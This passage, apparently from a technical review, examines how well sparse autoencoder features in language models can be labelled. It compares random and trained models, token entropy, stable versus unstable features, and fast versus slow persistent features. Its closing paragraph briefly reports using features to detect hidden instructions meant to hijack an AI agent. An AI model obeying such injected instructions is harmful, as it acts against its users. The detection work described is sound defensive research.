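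$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z},$$

which is a combination of new directions with the same sparse $\mathbf{z}$. An autoencoder can recover it just as before. Real layers are not purely linear, and in toy experiments random networks sometimes seemed to make the activations sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. In either case, the autoencoder can learn a feature for "tasks", the labelling model sees "tasks" in every example, and the judge finds it again in new text. None of this requires the language model to have computed anything.

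### Token entropy

To see whether the features from random models really were simpler, Heap and colleagues measured their token entropy. Let $p_v$ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on vocabulary item $v$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v .$$

If 90 per cent of a feature's activation is on " lock" and 10 per cent is on " locks", its entropy $H$ is 0.33. Raising $e$ to that power gives 1.4, roughly the number of tokens the feature covers. A feature spread evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.6.

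In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features depend less on single tokens. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise. The label scores had not shown this difference. The control's entropy was high throughout.

The clearest sign that features tied to few tokens are easier to explain comes from comparing individual features. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features with low entropy generally had higher fuzzing scores. The relationship was weaker in the trained model because it had some features, absent from the random models, that fired on many different tokens and still had good labels.

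Entropy measures how many different tokens a feature covers, not how abstract it is. A feature for "the" in mathematics has an entropy near zero even though it depends on the surrounding text, while a feature for words starting with L has a high entropy but depends only on the current token. Heap and colleagues calculated entropy from each feature's strongest activating examples, so a feature that fires weakly on many other words would look more token-specific than it is.

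### How far this applies to small models

The overlap between trained and random models was greatest in the largest model, which is larger than the small models discussed here. On Pythia-70M, random versions scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues also found clearly lower scores for a random one-layer model. So in the smallest models, a high average score is somewhat better evidence that training has shaped the features.

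A high detection score still isn't good evidence for any one feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2 small and found that the autoencoders' features could also reach high detection scores.

An autoencoder that has learned little can get good label scores even on a trained language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with part of each one fixed at, or held close to, its random starting values. In one version, the encoder vectors never changed, so training could adjust only each feature's threshold and decoder vector. In another, the decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for their labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The researchers ran this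 test only once per configuration, so the 0.03 gap could be partly noise.

One possible explanation is that a random direction with a high threshold responds only to the few tokens whose vectors happen to be closest to it. Such a feature would be easy to label even though those tokens weren't chosen for their meaning. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that current scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

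### Obvious words with vague labels

The same experiments are evidence against the idea that labellers rarely miss the word. Heap and colleagues print a random sample of features from Pythia-6.9B, with three of the strongest examples for each. Nine of these features come from the random versions, and each is active on the same token in all three of its examples. A person would find this pattern in seconds, but only three of the nine labels contain the token.

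| Active token | Start or gist of the automatic label |
|---|---|
| papers | The word "papers" in references to written documents |
| Pul | Words with "Pul", as in Pulitzer, and also "Looking" |
| tasks | Nouns for tasks and jobs, with some proper nouns |
| small | Adjectives describing size |
| trainers | People who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations |
| Stark | People or entities with authority over something |
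| Christian | Proper nouns and nouns related to religion or technology |
| Fest | The beginning or end of a proper noun or foreign word |
| lat | Nouns or adjectives found in various contexts |

One of the "trainers" examples is about running shoes, and the "Christian" examples include the middle name of Hans Christian Andersen. The labelling model seems to have generated a meaning to cover all the passages, although they shared only a word. It was probably given more than these three examples, and weaker ones may have contained other tokens. The instructions could also have caused the error, because the pipeline comes from Paulo and colleagues, who tell the model not to concentrate on important tokens.

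Vague labels can still score fairly well. For example, "Nouns for tasks and jobs" fits the marked word "tasks" and rules out most other words that a fuzzing test might mark. A judge can therefore use the label to separate the two sets of examples even if it doesn't identify the feature's rule. For features like these, a list of active tokens would be a better label than the labelling model's description and would take almost no compute to produce.

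### Features that come back in every run

The strongest evidence against simply saying that token-level features are easier to explain comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who studied whether features reappear when training is repeated. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. The training runs used the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

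They took one autoencoder as a reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95. A feature counted as present if some decoder vector in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. If that happened in $X$ of the 95, the feature's reappearance rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{X}{95}.$$

They call a feature stable if the rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About half the features were stable and about a tenth unstable.

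The two groups have very different labels. The table shows the share of labels that contain certain words, counting only labels with a detection score above 0.7.

| Word in the label | Unstable (1,020 features) | Stable (6,547 features) |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| starting | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| letter | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| phrase | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| expression | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| construction | 0.8% | 6.0% |

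Stable features also had better labels, which reached a perfect detection score about 4.5 times as often as the labels of unstable features. GPT-5 sorted 100 new features into the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy using only their labels. It had been given 100 sorted examples but not told what the groups were.

The features with the most labels about spelling also have the worst label scores, which suggests that patterns in the text's surface are not always easy to explain.

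However, in these two groups combined, most features with the word "substring" in their labels reappear in nearly every run. Unstable features are more likely to have such a label, but stable features are so much more numerous that they account for about 740 of these labels (11.3 per cent of 6,547), compared with about 400 for unstable features.

Token-level features appear among both the stable and the unstable examples, so the split doesn't match the one between token-level and abstract features. The stable examples include features for the words "lock" and "firm" and for words starting with "L". The unstable ones include features for "Tor", "Tro", "wr" and "cran", and one with a muddled label about the word "batch" and capitalised substrings like "Dow".

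Likewise, we can't tell from low token entropy which group a feature belongs to, because both groups contain features that fire on few tokens and features that fire on many. The stable features range from single words and tight groups of synonyms to concepts with many wordings, while the unstable ones range from short fragments to punctuation and formatting. The difference between "lock" and "Tor" is that "lock" is a word, while "Tor" is a piece of many unrelated words.

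### Is the label wrong or the judge bad at spelling?

The 4.5-fold difference in perfect scores may overstate how much worse the substring labels are. In the test that Gerasimov and colleagues describe, 12 of the 14 texts activate the feature, and the judge must recognise all 12 to get a perfect score. If it spots a word with the right letters 95 per cent of the time, it will recognise all 12 in only 54 per cent of tests, even with a flawless label. If it does so 99 per cent of the time, that rises to 89 per cent. Substring labels could therefore miss many perfect scores because the judge is slightly weak at spelling.

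The labels may also be a cause, since some plainly didn't fit their own examples. Gerasimov and colleagues don't report scores from a string-matching program, which would separate the two causes.

### Unstable features and their shared space

The unstable features also contribute less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They fire at 0.18 per cent of positions on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable features, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Judging by the averages, that removes about 1.6 times as many activations. Switching off the unstable features still barely reduced the accuracy of the reconstruction and only modestly worsened next-token prediction. Switching off the stable features did much more damage, partly because some of them fire much more strongly and so add more to the vector with each activation.

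The decoder vectors of unstable features lie in a smaller region than those of stable features, and that region is much the same in every run, which suggests that unstable features are not just noise. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, the effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of vectors is spread, was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for equally large sets of stable ones. The main directions of the unstable set in one autoencoder also described the unstable sets in the others well.

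A plane can be described with many equally good pairs of axes, and the same may be true of this region. Different training runs could find the same region but divide it up differently. An experiment with artificial data in 32 dimensions showed that this can happen. In that data, 80 true features had their own independent directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time.

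If GPT-2 represents some spelling information in such a region, one autoencoder might have a feature that mostly covers words with "Tor" and another a feature that covers a mixture of "Tor", "Tro" and "To", and neither would be more correct. This could also explain the poor labels, since an arbitrary slice of the region need not match any rule a person would think of. The artificial data show only that the mechanism is possible, and Gerasimov and colleagues say it may not account for every unstable feature.

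The share of unstable features also varies between dictionaries. An ordinary ReLU autoencoder on the same layer had under 1 per cent, though its reconstruction was worse. In GPT-2's TopK dictionaries of this size, the share fell from 21.9 per cent in layer 4 to 3.1 per cent in layer 10. More training reduced the share only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of layer 7's features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

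Choosing features for stability improved the labels a little. The researchers pooled features from many runs, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. Its labels scored 0.850 on average, compared with 0.818 for those of a standard dictionary.

### Fast and slow features

A comparison by Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, comes out in favour of local features. Their autoencoder lets each feature carry some of its activation forward to later tokens. If $a_j^{(t)}$ is the new activation of feature $j$ at token $t$, its running state is

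$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)},$$

and the decoder reconstructs the residual stream from these states. Training sets $\lambda_j$ separately for each feature. With $\lambda_j$ near 0, the state follows the current token. A feature for cosmology in Gemma-2-2B has a $\lambda_j$ of 0.918, so 43 per cent of its state is left after ten tokens without new activation.

The researchers call a feature fast if its $\lambda_j$ is in the lowest half and slow if it is in the top 1 per cent. Fast features respond mainly to local patterns, such as "all of", the letters "mk" in mathematical markup, or "function" in JavaScript. Slow features stay active while a passage continues on the same subject. For each feature, GPT-4o mini wrote a label from the examples with the strongest activations and then predicted whether the feature's activation would exceed a threshold in new passages.

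| Model | Fast | Slow | All features | Ordinary BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Fast features score about 0.1 higher in both models. The example scores that Luo and colleagues print are all 0.86, 0.93 or 1.00, which would correspond to 12, 13 or 14 correct answers out of 14. If each feature is scored on 14 questions, the gap is a little over one answer per feature.

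The score doesn't seem to fall steadily as features get slower. If the average for all features comes from a representative sample, the 49 per cent of features between the two groups must average about 0.79 in Pythia, below the slow features' 0.84. In Gemma they would average about 0.81, close to the slow group. The most local features therefore seem unusually easy to label, but the most contextual ones don't seem unusually hard.

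The test also puts slow features at a disadvantage. It scores the new activation $a_j^{(t)}$, not the state $h_j^{(t)}$, where information about the subject builds up. Slow features receive new activation more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, while fast ones do so at nouns. The label "cosmology" may therefore describe a slow feature's state well but be a poor predictor of when it receives new activation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

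Labels for individual slow features can score as high as 1.00, as they did for a weather and climate feature and one for a branch of mathematics. The researchers printed only examples above 0.85, so these scores don't show what is typical. In another autoencoder they tested, which assigns features to a high-level and a low-level group in advance, the two groups scored nearly the same (0.87 and 0.89 in Pythia, 0.85 and 0.86 in Gemma).

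### Sorting the evidence by kind

None of these comparisons cleanly separates the kinds of feature. The "fast" group contains half a dictionary, including features for words, fragments and stock phrases, and the "unstable" group contains features for fragments, punctuation and some names. But the results are easier to reconcile if some kinds of feature are harder to explain than others.

| Kind | What a good label needs | Usual fault | Ease |
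|---|---|---|---|
| Whole word | The word | A vague category or extra detail | Easy |
| Token in context | The word and the kind of text | One of the two is missing | Fairly easy, with the right examples |
| Letter | The letter, its place and the exceptions | The exceptions are missing | Easy to name, hard to get right |
| Fragment | The exact token or run of letters | A topic, or the wrong letters | Often hard |
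| Abstract | A meaning that covers many wordings | Too narrow or too broad | Varies most |

All the reasons to expect token-level features to be easier to explain apply to whole-word features. Their labels usually contain the word, and for the features most dominated by one word, about four in five labels do. The low-entropy features in random models show that naming the word is enough for a good score. When a whole-word feature has a bad label, it is usually because the labelling model described a category instead of the word.

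The label for a token-in-context feature must give both the token and its context, but the strongest examples may make only one of these clear. If every example is a dollar sign in a formula, the labeller can't tell whether the formula matters. Passages with the same token in other kinds of text would show whether it does. With such examples, the label can still be short, as with the fast feature for "function" in JavaScript, which scored 1.00.

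The examples used to check a letter feature never include the words lost to absorption, which start with the right letter but don't activate the feature. Letter features still look as easy to explain as whole-word features, because a description like "words starting with L" is short and anyone can check it against the examples.

Features that fire on word fragments lack most of the advantages that make other token-level features easier to explain. The "lat" feature in a random model fired inside "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness". The evidence is all in one token, but the passages are about unrelated things, so a labelling model that doesn't attend to spelling won't find the pattern. The judge also has to attend to spelling when it applies the label. If the feature covers an arbitrary part of a shared region, there may be no simple rule to find. A fragment that is always the same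 token should be much easier to explain than a run of letters shared by many tokens, but the published scores don't distinguish between these cases.

Abstract features vary the most in how easily they can be explained. Some have high token entropy and a good label, and Heap and colleagues found these only in the trained model. Abstract features also include many stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues describe in terms of phrases and grammatical roles. In *Beyond Token Scale*, chunk-level autoencoders had both more high-level features and more readable labels, though the model was larger and the test was based on whole passages. But some abstract features have no clear pattern, and these lower the average for any group that includes them.

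Features for whole words are probably easier to explain than the average abstract feature, but features for word fragments are not. A feature for a well-defined topic can be easier to explain than one for a fragment or for a letter with many exceptions. None of these experiments tested this directly, which would require taking features of each kind from one dictionary, matching them for how often they fire, and scoring them on the same mix of weakly activating, strongly activating and deliberately difficult texts.

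### An easy label may be of little use

A label can be easy to write because there is little to learn from the feature. Anyone with the text can already see where "lock" occurs, so knowing that a perfect "lock" feature fired there adds nothing. One way to measure this is to ask how uncertain the feature's firing still is once the current token is known. If the feature fires on a share $q_t$ of the occurrences of token $t$, which makes up a share $p_t$ of the text, the remaining uncertainty in bits per position is

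$$H(F \mid T) = -\sum_t p_t \big[\,q_t \log_2 q_t + (1-q_t)\log_2(1-q_t)\,\big].$$

For a "lock" feature that fires on every "lock" and nothing else, each $q_t$ is 0 or 1 and the total is zero. If another feature fires on "the" only in mathematics, and 5 per cent of all cases of "the" are in mathematics, then learning whether it fired gives 0.29 bits at each "the", because it separates mathematical from other text. This feature is harder to label than the "lock" feature but provides more information.

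A letter feature that always misses "short" also scores zero, because the token still determines whether it fires. So the measure shows only how much the feature can reveal beyond the text, not whether its label is right.

A feature that scores zero can still be useful. The feature for "short" in Gemma-2-2B supplies the letter S when the model has to spell the word, and amplifying the one for "primary" makes the model write "school". Nobody could learn about these effects from the text alone. The labels "short" and "primary" leave them out, and a perfect detection score would not reveal the omission.

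Contextual features can be useful despite their worse labels. When Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects, a simple classifier could identify the current subject from the slowest features nearly as well as from features chosen using the known subjects. They also tested whether features could reveal hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. Fast features worked better right at the end of the suspicious passage, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next few hundred tokens, while slow features kept a clearer signal.
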